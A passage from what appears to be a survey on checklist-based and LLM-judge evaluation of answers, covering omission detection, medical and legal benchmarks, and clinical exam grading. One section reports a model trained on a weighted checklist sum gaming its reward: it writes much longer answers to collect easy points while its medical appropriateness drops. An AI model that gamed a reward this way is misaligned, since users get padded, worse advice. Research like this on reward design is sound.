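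The judge often misapplied the added item. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, and a second model that reviewed a sample of these verdicts found 52% of the sample unwarranted. Adding checklist terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 82%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%. The item therefore penalized padding much more than it penalized leaving out the most important advice. An item that named the key point might do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

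Such an item would suit an emergency better than a news article or a company filing, where readers need several points, each emphasized according to its importance. Even in medicine, the most important point may depend on something the user hasn't mentioned. When a parent writes only "My baby has a fever", the right advice depends partly on the baby's age and other symptoms. A response can therefore meet one of the physicians' items for this case either by asking for the missing information or by giving separate advice for each likely situation.

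## Harmful omissions

A reader can check a false statement or find a buried warning, but can't find a warning that the answer leaves out. If a parent writes "My baby has a fever", the reply may be accurate, well organised and reassuring but leave out any question about the baby's age, and the parent has no way to tell that something is missing.

### Three kinds of omission

To recognise an omission, a judge needs some idea of what the answer should have contained. Sometimes the checklist supplies it. If the list for the light-switch instructions has an item on turning off the power, the judge will notice that the step is missing and only has to decide how much to lower the score.

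Evaluators can sometimes find an omission by comparing the output with a reference, such as a model answer, a set of facts or the document that the output summarises. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as information that the patient needs and the reference contains but the generated instructions lack.

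Sometimes an answer omits a point that nobody foresaw. For example, a wall box with two switches may get its power from two circuits. Instructions to turn off the breaker for the light would pass the checklist item on power and match an ordinary reference answer, but the reader could still touch a live wire. The instructions should also say to test every wire in the box before touching any of them.

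### Why checking each claim can't find a gap

Methods such as FActScore check an answer one claim at a time. Let $A$ be the set of claims in the answer and $R$ the set of claims in a complete reference. Checking the answer's claims measures its precision, while checking how much of the reference it covers measures its recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

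Suppose the complete light-switch instructions have ten steps, and an answer gives all of them except turning off the power. Its precision is 9/9, or 100%, the same as that of the full instructions. An answer that gives a single step, correctly, would also have a precision of 100%. Deleting a doubtful claim can raise precision, so training on precision alone rewards a model for writing less.

Recall falls to 9/10, but only because it is calculated against the reference. A judge without a reference has to work out from its own knowledge what the answer should contain. Recall also counts every omission equally, so it would still be 9/10 if the missing step were only wiping the cover plate.

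### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters. Each judge model saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang compared four sets of instructions, each for a single call to the judge:

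- Split the candidate answer into claims and check each one against the reference.
- Read the answer as a whole, considering its correctness, completeness and unsupported details, without splitting it.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Split both.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question had two candidate answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference answer. The other gave only the first half of the expected answers in ASQA and QAMPARI, and was false in TruthfulQA.

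The table shows how often each judge gave the right label on ASQA. Zhang didn't run Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the last two methods.

| Judge | Answer split | One overall reading | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 97.50% | 90.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% | 80.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 86.75% | 75.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | – | – |

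Splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than one overall reading, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate. When splitting the answer, two of the judges scored little better than the 50% they would have got by calling every answer fully supported. GPT-4.1 labelled only 16% of the half-answers as incomplete when it split the answer, and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more text than the overall reading. Splitting both used 71% to 74% more and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

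On QAMPARI, the overall reading was already right more than 99% of the time, so splitting the reference could barely improve on it. Splitting the answer was still 1.75 to 7 points worse.

The instructions for splitting the answer didn't originally mention completeness, but this explains little of the difference. When Zhang tried a version that explicitly asked for it on a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the overall reading. The overall reading did better than one way of splitting and worse than another, which is a reason not to treat the ASQA results as favoring either approach in general.

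#### When splitting the answer works better

On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are false rather than incomplete, the four judges were 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate when they checked an answer claim by claim than when they judged it as a whole. The difference was statistically clear for only two of them. Zhang tentatively suggests that checking each claim helps a judge notice a contradiction but gives it no list of what is missing.

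The ranking also changed when Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand. These labels matched the constructed ones on 51 answers. The other nine were all ASQA half-answers that Zhang considered fully supported because their content was correct. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, 6 December 1865, but omitted the amendment's passage, which the reference also covered.

Against the hand labels, judges got 54 or 55 answers right by splitting the answer, 52 or 53 with the overall reading, and 50 to 52 by splitting the reference. Against the constructed labels, GPT-4.1 got 49, 50 and 56 right with the same three methods, respectively. A method that is good at noticing missing content loses points when that content isn't necessary under the labels. But these differences are only a few answers, and one person did all the labelling, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts.

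The constructed labels also suited the winning method unusually well. Half of the expected answers were missing by design, and a judge that lists the reference's claims checks for almost exactly that. The complete answers were an easy test too, because they copied the reference word for word.

Zhang therefore tested the judges on 100 answers written by models. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of these as complete. Some of the answers may really have been incomplete, so the test can't show whether the judges were too strict. Zhang also used a program to make partial versions by cutting the answers to about a third of their length, but it left 25 of them uncut.

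A judge should split the answer into separate claims when checking for false ones, and split the reference when checking for missing content. To label an omission as harmful, the judge must also consider whether the missing content matters to the person asking. For example, someone who asks when the Thirteenth Amendment became law loses nothing if the answer leaves out when Congress passed it.

### Severe harm from missing medical advice

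Medicine provides the best evidence on how often omissions could hurt someone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark based on 100 written consultations in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details to protect the patients and wrote ten variants of each case, all calling for the same advice as the original. Including the originals, the benchmark has 1,100 tasks.

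Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a particular blood test. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a good answer should recommend the action, so leaving it out was a harmful omission. A rating of 3 or less meant recommending it was harmful. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A language model judged each answer against the list, and its judgments agreed with physicians' about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

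The main analysis covered 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have caused a severe error in 37% of cases. All of these errors would have been omissions, so a system that recommended nothing would have received a perfect safety score if only bad advice were penalised.

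These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the answer exactly and did nothing else. The judge often counted advice as missing if an answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. But the list may lack useful actions that none of the eight models proposed.

NOHARM is a long checklist, so it shows that checklist items can capture harmful omissions when experts have rated each action beforehand. But physicians had to make 12,747 ratings for 100 cases, about 127 per case.

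#### Omissions in clinical summaries

Omissions are also common when models summarise medical records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), 10 physicians commented on 147 summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these physicians noted 46 omissions and only 5 invented facts. In a much larger count, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invented-fact rate of 1.47%.

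Frequent omissions aren't necessarily dangerous. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and invented facts in 42%, but the average error had little potential for harm. Clinicians leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters scored the AI summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and its advantages in those cases included not omitting important information.

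### When the same missing sentence is dangerous

Vinegar and bleach release toxic chlorine gas when they mix. Suppose two answers about cleaning a toilet both leave out the warning "Never mix vinegar with bleach." One suggests soaking the limescale in vinegar and then rinsing it away, so the omission probably does no harm. The other suggests pouring in vinegar and then bleach, so the same omission could put the user in hospital. The first answer also becomes dangerous if the user has mentioned that there is already bleach in the bowl.

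An item on whether the answer gives the warning gets the same verdict in all three cases, although the warning matters only if the reader is likely to use both chemicals. A checklist author can give the item a heavy weight if the user's message mentions bleach, but can't know in advance whether an answer will introduce bleach when the user hasn't mentioned it. A conditional item could require any answer that involves both chemicals to warn against mixing them, but it would cover only this pair.

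*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) studies how the reader affects what models leave out. It includes 22 medical cases, each written once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one, a patient has taken a high daily dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the GP won't prescribe the drug and the next appointment is six weeks away.

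Claude Opus 4.6 answered each version five times. Every answer to the psychiatrist included a schedule for reducing the dose, but none of the answers to the patient did. The model did warn the patient about stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get an emergency prescription. On a scale of omission harm from 0 to 4, the answers to the patient averaged 2.0 and those to the psychiatrist averaged 0.2.

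The missing schedule arguably matters more to the patient than to a psychiatrist, because only the psychiatrist can prescribe more pills. But a schedule could also do harm. According to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe full reduction. No guideline supports the specific ten-day plan in that answer.

The harm scores also depended heavily on the grading rules. The scores of 2.0 and 0.2 came from a detailed procedure in which Claude Opus 4.6 also checked each answer for six to eight critical actions that Gringras, a physician, listed. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated omission harm without that list, under rules that capped the rating at 1 for any answer that offered at least one practical way forward. Gemini gave a zero to 477 (86.6%) of the 551 answers that the detailed procedure rated 1 or higher.

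Two physicians who applied Gemini's rules agreed with Gemini at least about as well as they agreed with each other, so the rules probably explain much of the difference. The detailed procedure was more sensitive to omissions but not necessarily more accurate. Opus graded some of its own answers, and nobody checked its verdicts on the critical actions. The patient may also have been safer with a referral than with a schedule.

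### Asking what is missing

Since a checklist can't include every danger, its author might add an open question, such as "What is missing that could hurt this person?" *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes such a prompt, which tells the judge to look for the smallest omission that could cause even very slight harm. Almost any answer could fail this test, because there is nearly always something more to say.

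*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise incomplete medical answers. Three models judged answers using a three-point rating of missing content, a five-point scale of potential harm and a checklist for each question. Excluding one circular comparison, the chance that a model scored a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

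Adding examples and an explicit instruction to search for missing information made the model judges label more answers incomplete but didn't make them better at identifying the incomplete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

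On one of the two datasets, models had to write the checklists themselves, and those checklists did no better than guessing (0.50 to 0.51). Splitting the question into items seems to help little if the same kind of model has to come up with the items. But the strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, so a current frontier model might do better.

### Listing the facts first

When the output summarises a source, a judge can draw the checklist items from that source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared this method with asking directly about omissions. They made 500 flawed versions of accurate medical consultation notes, removing a fact from 298 and adding or altering something in the other 202.

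Eight simple judges read the transcript of each consultation and graded the notes. Counting ties as half, they scored the flawed note below the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and using software to improve the prompt didn't produce a usable detector.

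Fox and colleagues then had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grade how serious it would be to omit each one, and check the note for each fact. The table compares this method with the best simple judge with an adjustable threshold, and with a judge that was given extra room to reason and told in a single long prompt to list and check the facts.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
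|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge, one overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, flagging any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both the list and the separate verdicts helped. On a smaller set of notes with omissions, a judge that gave one overall score ranked 57% of the pairs correctly without the list and 63% with it. With a similar list and a separate verdict on each fact, the figure rose to 79%. This is good evidence for judging each part separately when a source can supply the parts. Some of the researchers work for an evaluation company, but the company's own judge was among those that did poorly.

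The methods still missed most omissions, and they did worst when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. The method with separate steps caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. A busy doctor who looks only under "Allergies" could miss a drug allergy mentioned under another heading. On 261 notes from real products, the methods used the same thresholds but flagged far more of the notes in which an earlier review had found no error (22.4% with separate steps and 44.2% with the long prompt).

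A reference can be incomplete too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Even a perfect record of the conversation can't show that the doctor forgot to ask about allergies.

### Learning from past failures and past choices

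Earlier failures can suggest checklist items that a source doesn't, and Chen and colleagues' survey describes checklists built from such failures. If a reader touches a live wire after following instructions for a box with two circuits, a new item can check whether later answers say to test every wire. The item can catch a repeat of the failure, but only after someone has noticed the first one and traced it to the missing advice.

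Lin and colleagues trained a model on clinicians' past choices, recorded in 5,000 hospital stays, to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would cover in the summary. To check a new AI summary, their system picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and a language model checks whether it covers them.

The system learned from what clinicians had done. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 as meaningful omissions, an average of 5.6 per summary. The average fell to 3.3 when a language model judged the importance of each sentence instead.

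The clinicians often disagreed, however, and both confirmed only 71 of the 250. They also saw a short explanation with each suggestion, which may have influenced them. Because they reviewed only the suggestions, the experiment doesn't show how many omissions the system missed. If clinicians routinely leave out something that patients need, a system trained on their summaries will probably rank it as unimportant.

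## Whether overall judgements carry information that item scores miss

When a reader's overall judgement of an answer differs from its checklist score, the reader may have noticed something that no item covers. But the reader may have been careless, or impressed by the answer's length. To find out which, researchers need other evidence of the answer's quality, or a second reader.

### Lawyers who scored and compared

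*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the legal benchmark in Nagl's survey, is the most direct test so far. It uses 30 tasks from a private collection that former law-firm lawyers wrote for Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks include making a contract clause more favourable to a client and drafting questions for prospective jurors. Each task has an expert-written checklist of 2 to 26 items, and the checklists can deduct points for faults.

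To know which answers were better without relying on either method, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so the results wouldn't depend on one unusual draft. The differences between levels were deliberately modest, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

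Fifty-one lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the checklist or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, producing 1,539 checklist scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

| | Pairwise comparison | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate: how often a lawyer's judgement favoured the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
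| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per comparison or score | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5 and a correlation of 0. The win rates differed by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

### Why the correlations are so far apart

The correlations suggest that comparison is nearly perfect and the checklists nearly useless, while the win rates show a much smaller difference. This is partly because the correlation compares the order of only three levels, so without ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 for each task. Swapping two neighbouring levels in a correct ordering lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

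Pooling matters too. Before calculating the correlation, the researchers combined all the judgements on a task, which came to about 17 for each pair of levels. Suppose 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of preferring the higher level and decide independently. The chance that most of them prefer it is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.669^{k}\,0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93$$

If each lawyer has a 54.2% chance of being right, the majority is right about 64% of the time. A 13-percentage-point gap between individuals therefore becomes a 29-point gap between majorities.

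The comparisons behaved much like this example. After pooling, they put 91% of the pairs of levels in the right order. The pooled checklist scores ordered only 57% correctly, barely more than individual lawyers did. Averaging removes random errors, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it can't remove errors that come from the list itself. Having more lawyers use the same checklists would probably not have helped much.

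The correlation is more useful for ranking AI models using many judgements, while the win rate is more useful when one lawyer chooses between two drafts. Based on the win rate, the lawyer would pick the lower-level draft about a third of the time.

### The better answers were also longer

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Someone who always chose the longer answer would have picked the higher-level one far more often than the lawyers did.

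To find out how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer but had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer, so that an answer that had been 400 words shorter than the excellent one became about 400 words longer than it. The share of comparisons in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

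A simple model divides the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that doesn't:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about 66% of the advantage over guessing is associated with length. The model predicts that lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time if the two answers had been equally long. The estimate is imprecise, and the share not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

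This result weakens the claim that the lawyers recognised a quality the checklists missed, but it doesn't prove that they were biased. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them in other ways. In the original comparisons, lawyers were also no more likely to choose the higher level when the difference in length was larger. The follow-up didn't include checklist scoring, so it can't show how much length affected those scores.

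The most experienced lawyers also did worst. Those with at least 20 years of experience had a win rate of 0.557 with comparison and 0.506 with checklists, while those with 4 to 7 years had 0.743 and 0.555. If comparison works because it draws on knowledge that experts can't put into words, it should have helped the senior group most. But that group had only seven lawyers, and they may have disagreed with the prompt about what makes legal work excellent.

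### What the legal checklists could detect

Scores on individual items differed little between the levels. When the researchers compared the points that answers from different levels got on the same item, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

Nobody had validated the checklists for detecting these differences. The researchers later examined 84 items from five of the lists and found that 80% concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A list with few items on depth or ambiguity gives little credit for either. The experiment therefore shows that comparison did better than these checklists, but other checklists might have done better, such as ones with an item on whether a memo recommends a course of action.

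Some of the information may also have been in the item scores but lost when the scores were added up. When GPT-5.4 used the checklists, excellent answers earned an average of 10.3 points and lost 3.0 for faults, while intermediate answers earned 9.4 and lost 1.9. Without the deductions, the excellent answers had the higher average on 83% of tasks, compared with 37% with them included. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores raised the figure only from 57% to 63%.

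The six qualities also rose and fell together, which is unusual in real work. A memo can be thorough but unclear, or precise but give no advice, and a judge must then decide which matters more. The researchers tested such mixtures with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Over 1,500 pairs, its win rate was 0.58 with comparison and 0.45 with checklists, but no lawyers judged these answers.

All eight models tested did better with comparison. The gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 0.890 against 0.465. But models may also be responding to superficial features. Word count, headings and similar features predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices better than they predicted the lawyers' choices.

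Comparison can also look better than scoring for reasons unrelated to what the judge notices. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), models reviewed research papers, and comparison seemed to match human scores better than direct ratings did, but only because the direct ratings were miscalibrated, as a strict teacher's marks might be. The advantage disappeared after recalibration. Miscalibration can't explain the JudgmentBench result, because its measures depend only on the order of the answers.

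### Practical exams for doctors

Medical schools have used both kinds of grading side by side for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move between rooms called stations and do a short task in each, often with an actor playing the patient. In the traditional format, an examiner fills in a checklist and gives an overall grade for the same performance.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family doctors, 14 in each group. The experienced doctors got higher overall ratings than the trainees but lower checklist scores. A doctor who quickly recognises depression may skip questions that a student works through one by one, and lose a point for each. If so, the overall ratings reflected expertise that the checklist missed because it rewarded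 thoroughness.

Many medical educators came to accept that checklists can't detect expertise, although the claim rested mainly on this small study of two psychiatry stations. In 2019, Wood and Pugh tested the claim at 27 stations, using exams taken by doctors in their first four years of training in internal medicine. There was only one station where overall ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. But these doctors were all still in training, so the study could not have shown the effect if doctors start to skip questions only after many years of practice.

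A broader 2015 review of 45 studies, cited in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020), also favours checklists more than the older research did. In these studies, health professionals carried out simulated tasks such as surgery and resuscitation. Checklist scores and overall ratings had an average correlation of 0.76. Examiners agreed with each other about equally well using either one, with an average reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings.

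In some exams, overall ratings and checklist scores agree much less. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the correlation between them was only 0.19 among 144 participants. Scores on a separate knowledge test correlated at 0.27 with the overall rating and 0.14 with the checklist score. The overall rating may have captured something the checklist missed, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in a group this small. The checklist was also unreliable, so its low correlations may be weak evidence about better checklists.

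### Students who pass one way and not the other

Even when the two scores are highly correlated, they can lead to different decisions about who should pass. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, looked for such cases at the University of Leeds. The table shows the results for 230 students at one station.

| | Overall grade of clear pass or better | Overall grade of borderline or fail |
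|---|---|---|
| Passed the checklist | 166 | 26 |
| Failed the checklist | 9 | 29 |

The checklist and the overall grade gave different results for 35 students, or 15%. Pell and colleagues suggest that examiners often hesitate to pass students who do well on a checklist because they have seen something it doesn't cover, such as unsafe or unprofessional behaviour.

However, the way Leeds sets its pass marks could also explain most of this imbalance. All 26 students who passed only the checklist had a borderline overall grade, and none of the seven students whom the examiners clearly failed passed the checklist. Leeds sets the checklist's pass mark at the score expected of a borderline student, so roughly half of the borderline students should pass it. Pell and colleagues counted every borderline grade as not passing, so borderline students who passed the checklist became mismatches. The nine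 students who failed the checklist but clearly passed overall are better evidence of a real disagreement, and the examiners were more generous to them than the checklist was.

At another station, 25 students failed the checklist but got at least a clear pass overall, while 8 had the opposite result. Pell and colleagues think the examiners applied their own criteria, perhaps from personal experience, and might need clearer guidance. Over four years of exams, about 15% to 20% of stations had a substantial mismatch, lopsided results among borderline students, or both. The researchers use such figures to find stations to investigate. The checklist may lack an important item, but the examiners may also be poorly trained or unsure what the station is meant to test.

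### Predicting the overall mark

Pass and fail are crude categories, so researchers also use regression to predict the overall mark from the checklist. They usually measure success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in overall marks that the prediction explains. In a final-year exam at Leeds with 13 stations, Homer and colleagues found a median $R^2$ of 0.53 between checklist scores and examiners' overall grades. The median was 0.51 with simpler item weights, so the checklist left about half of the variation unexplained in both cases.

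Part of this half comes from examiners' inconsistency rather than from qualities missing from the checklist. In the 1968 study of American law professors, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, so even a checklist that captured everything the professors agreed on could have explained only about 58% of the variation in those grades. Nagl reports a similar reliability, 0.63, for three reviewers who graded German legal case solutions blind.

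An overall mark can also differ from a checklist score because the marker gives familiar criteria different weights. Tomas, Whitt and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics*, studied 3,436 essay answers from exams at a British university. Markers gave each answer an overall mark and rated it on seven criteria. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the overall mark from the seven ratings.

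The department's planning team had expected critical reflection and the development of an argument to account for 50% of the mark in the second year and 60% in the third, but in the model they accounted for 32% and 31%. Explaining concepts and using relevant literature together accounted for just over half in both years. The overall marks therefore show what the markers rewarded in practice, but not that they had noticed a quality missing from the list.

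Tomas and colleagues report how much each criterion contributed to the prediction, but not how much variation remained unexplained. They also treated every mark as correct and didn't collect several markers' judgements of the same essay, so they couldn't have separated an insight that other markers would share from one marker's personal taste.

Some researchers instead test whether an overall rating improves a prediction that already uses the checklist. *Exploring the introduction of entrustment rating scales* does this when predicting examiners' ratings of how far they would trust a medical student to work without supervision. At an exam station about a herniated disc, the overall rating had a standardised weight of 0.53 and the checklist only 0.11. At one about facial nerve pain, the checklist had the larger weight, 0.30 against 0.21. But trust is itself an overall impression of the student,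 so a halo effect could make the trust rating and the overall rating rise together even if neither contained anything useful that the checklist lacked.

### Whether independent judges agree about the remainder

A second judge makes it possible to separate information from noise. Suppose answer $a$ has checklist score $C_a$, and judge $j$ gives it the overall mark

$$H_{aj} = \beta_0 + \beta C_a + u_a + e_{aj}$$

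Here $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ are numbers that the regression estimates. The term $u_a$ stands for anything the checklist misses but judges generally notice, such as a contradiction between two pages. The term $e_{aj}$ is the judge's own error or taste. With only one judge, nobody can tell these two terms apart, because the regression leaves only their sum, called the residual. If two judges work independently, their errors should be unrelated, and the correlation between their residuals is

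$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(u)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Suppose the regression predicts a mark of 60 for an essay, and two lecturers give it 68 and 67. That could be chance, but if the lecturers tend to depart from the prediction in the same direction over many essays, they are responding to something that the checklist score doesn't reflect. If their departures are unrelated, the variation that the checklist doesn't explain is noise. When the checklist explains half of the variation in marks and the correlation $r$ between the lecturers' departures is 0.4, shared judgement makes up 20% of the total variation and noise makes up 30%.

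The averages from the 2015 review allow a rough version of this calculation. A reliability of 0.78 means that examiners agree on about 78% of the variation in overall ratings. A correlation of 0.76 means that checklist scores explain $0.76^2$, or about 58%, of the total variation. That seems to leave about 20% that examiners agree on but checklist scores don't explain.

Most of this remainder could come from mistakes in filling in the checklists. If an examiner fails to tick an item that a student met, other examiners may still give the student credit in their overall ratings, and the list will seem to lack an item. The checklists had a reliability of 0.81, so removing their random errors would raise the explained share to about $0.58/0.81$, or 71%. Only about 7% would then remain. This figure is very uncertain because the averages come from different sets of studies. If the same examiners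 gave both scores, a halo effect could also have made the checklists look better than they were. Still, by this estimate, noise in the two scores could account for most of the 42% that the checklists seemed to leave unexplained.

A study testing whether overall judgements add information to item scores should have several people answer the items and average their verdicts. Other people should give the overall marks without seeing the checklist or each other's marks. The regression should include the separate items, not just their total. Otherwise, judges may appear to agree on something the checklist misses when the items already capture it and the total weights them badly.

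Judges can also share a bias. Two lawyers who both like long answers will tend to mark them above the prediction, so their residuals will be correlated. Adding length to the regression would reveal this, but it would also remove any real benefit of a fuller answer from the residuals. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models often repeat each other's errors, which makes them poor second judges for the same reason.

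JudgmentBench can't settle the question, because two lawyers compared exactly the same pair of answers only three times. More often, they compared different versions written at the same two levels for the same task. Two lawyers then preferred the same level 55.3% of the time. If they shared nothing except a 66.9% chance of preferring the higher level, they would agree

$$0.669^2 + 0.331^2 \approx 55.7\%$$

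of the time. The lawyers therefore showed no extra agreement about the levels, but they may still have agreed about strengths and faults in particular answers.

A follow-up could take pairs of answers that get the same verdict on every item and have several lawyers compare each pair independently. If the lawyers agreed no more often than chance, there would be no sign that their overall judgements added anything to the checklist. If they agreed much more often, and length or style couldn't explain it, the checklist would be missing something that lawyers can recognise. They might be able to name it and write a new item, or they might keep agreeing without being able to say why.

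## Whether the same items work better when combined differently

A weighted sum can hide important information in the item verdicts. For example, ten minor items can together outweigh the item on advising someone to call an ambulance. A different rule for combining the verdicts might fix this without adding or rewriting any items.

### Higher coverage and worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the most thorough test of this idea. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with about 30 checklist items each, using the weighted sum of the items as the reward. They scored its answers to HealthBench conversations on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the items specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus items, which were not used in training.

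Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

Two AI judges that compared answers without a checklist also preferred the untrained model's answers. Among the pairs on which each judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, although their instructions told them to consider unnecessary length. No clinician read the answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gave the main scores. On a separate set of physicians' verdicts on the consensus items, it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 compared with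 0.65).

When a parent wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters. It failed both consensus items that applied, which covered giving a clear emergency referral and handling the missing details. A model trained with the researchers' method replied with 5,277 characters and passed both.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and attributed it to items missing from the checklists. The researchers here attribute theirs mainly to compensation, meaning that a model that can't reliably tell how urgent a case is can make up the lost points by giving unrequested advice.

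### Credit only for complete groups

Their method, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and choosing tests. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every item in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer meets item $i$, or avoids the fault that item $i$ describes, and 0 otherwise. If $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights, ignoring signs, then

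$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only when every item in the group passes.

Awarding points only when every item in a group is met changes what a model gains from an easy item. Suppose a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water are worth 1 point each, and the model gets the urgency right 10% of the time. Under a weighted sum, adding the reminder to every answer gains 1 point per answer. If the two items form a group worth 2 points, adding the reminder gains only 0.2 points per answer on average, because it counts only when the decision is also right. Once the model always includes the reminder, each correct decision adds 2 points under the grouped scoring, compared with 1 under the sum.

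Grouping can't penalise a fault that no item mentions, such as burying the urgent advice. The researchers therefore had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrite each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names something that costs the answer the whole group. One of their checklists has 32 items for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rewritten version has four groups:

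| Group | Weight | One way to fail it |
|---|---|---|
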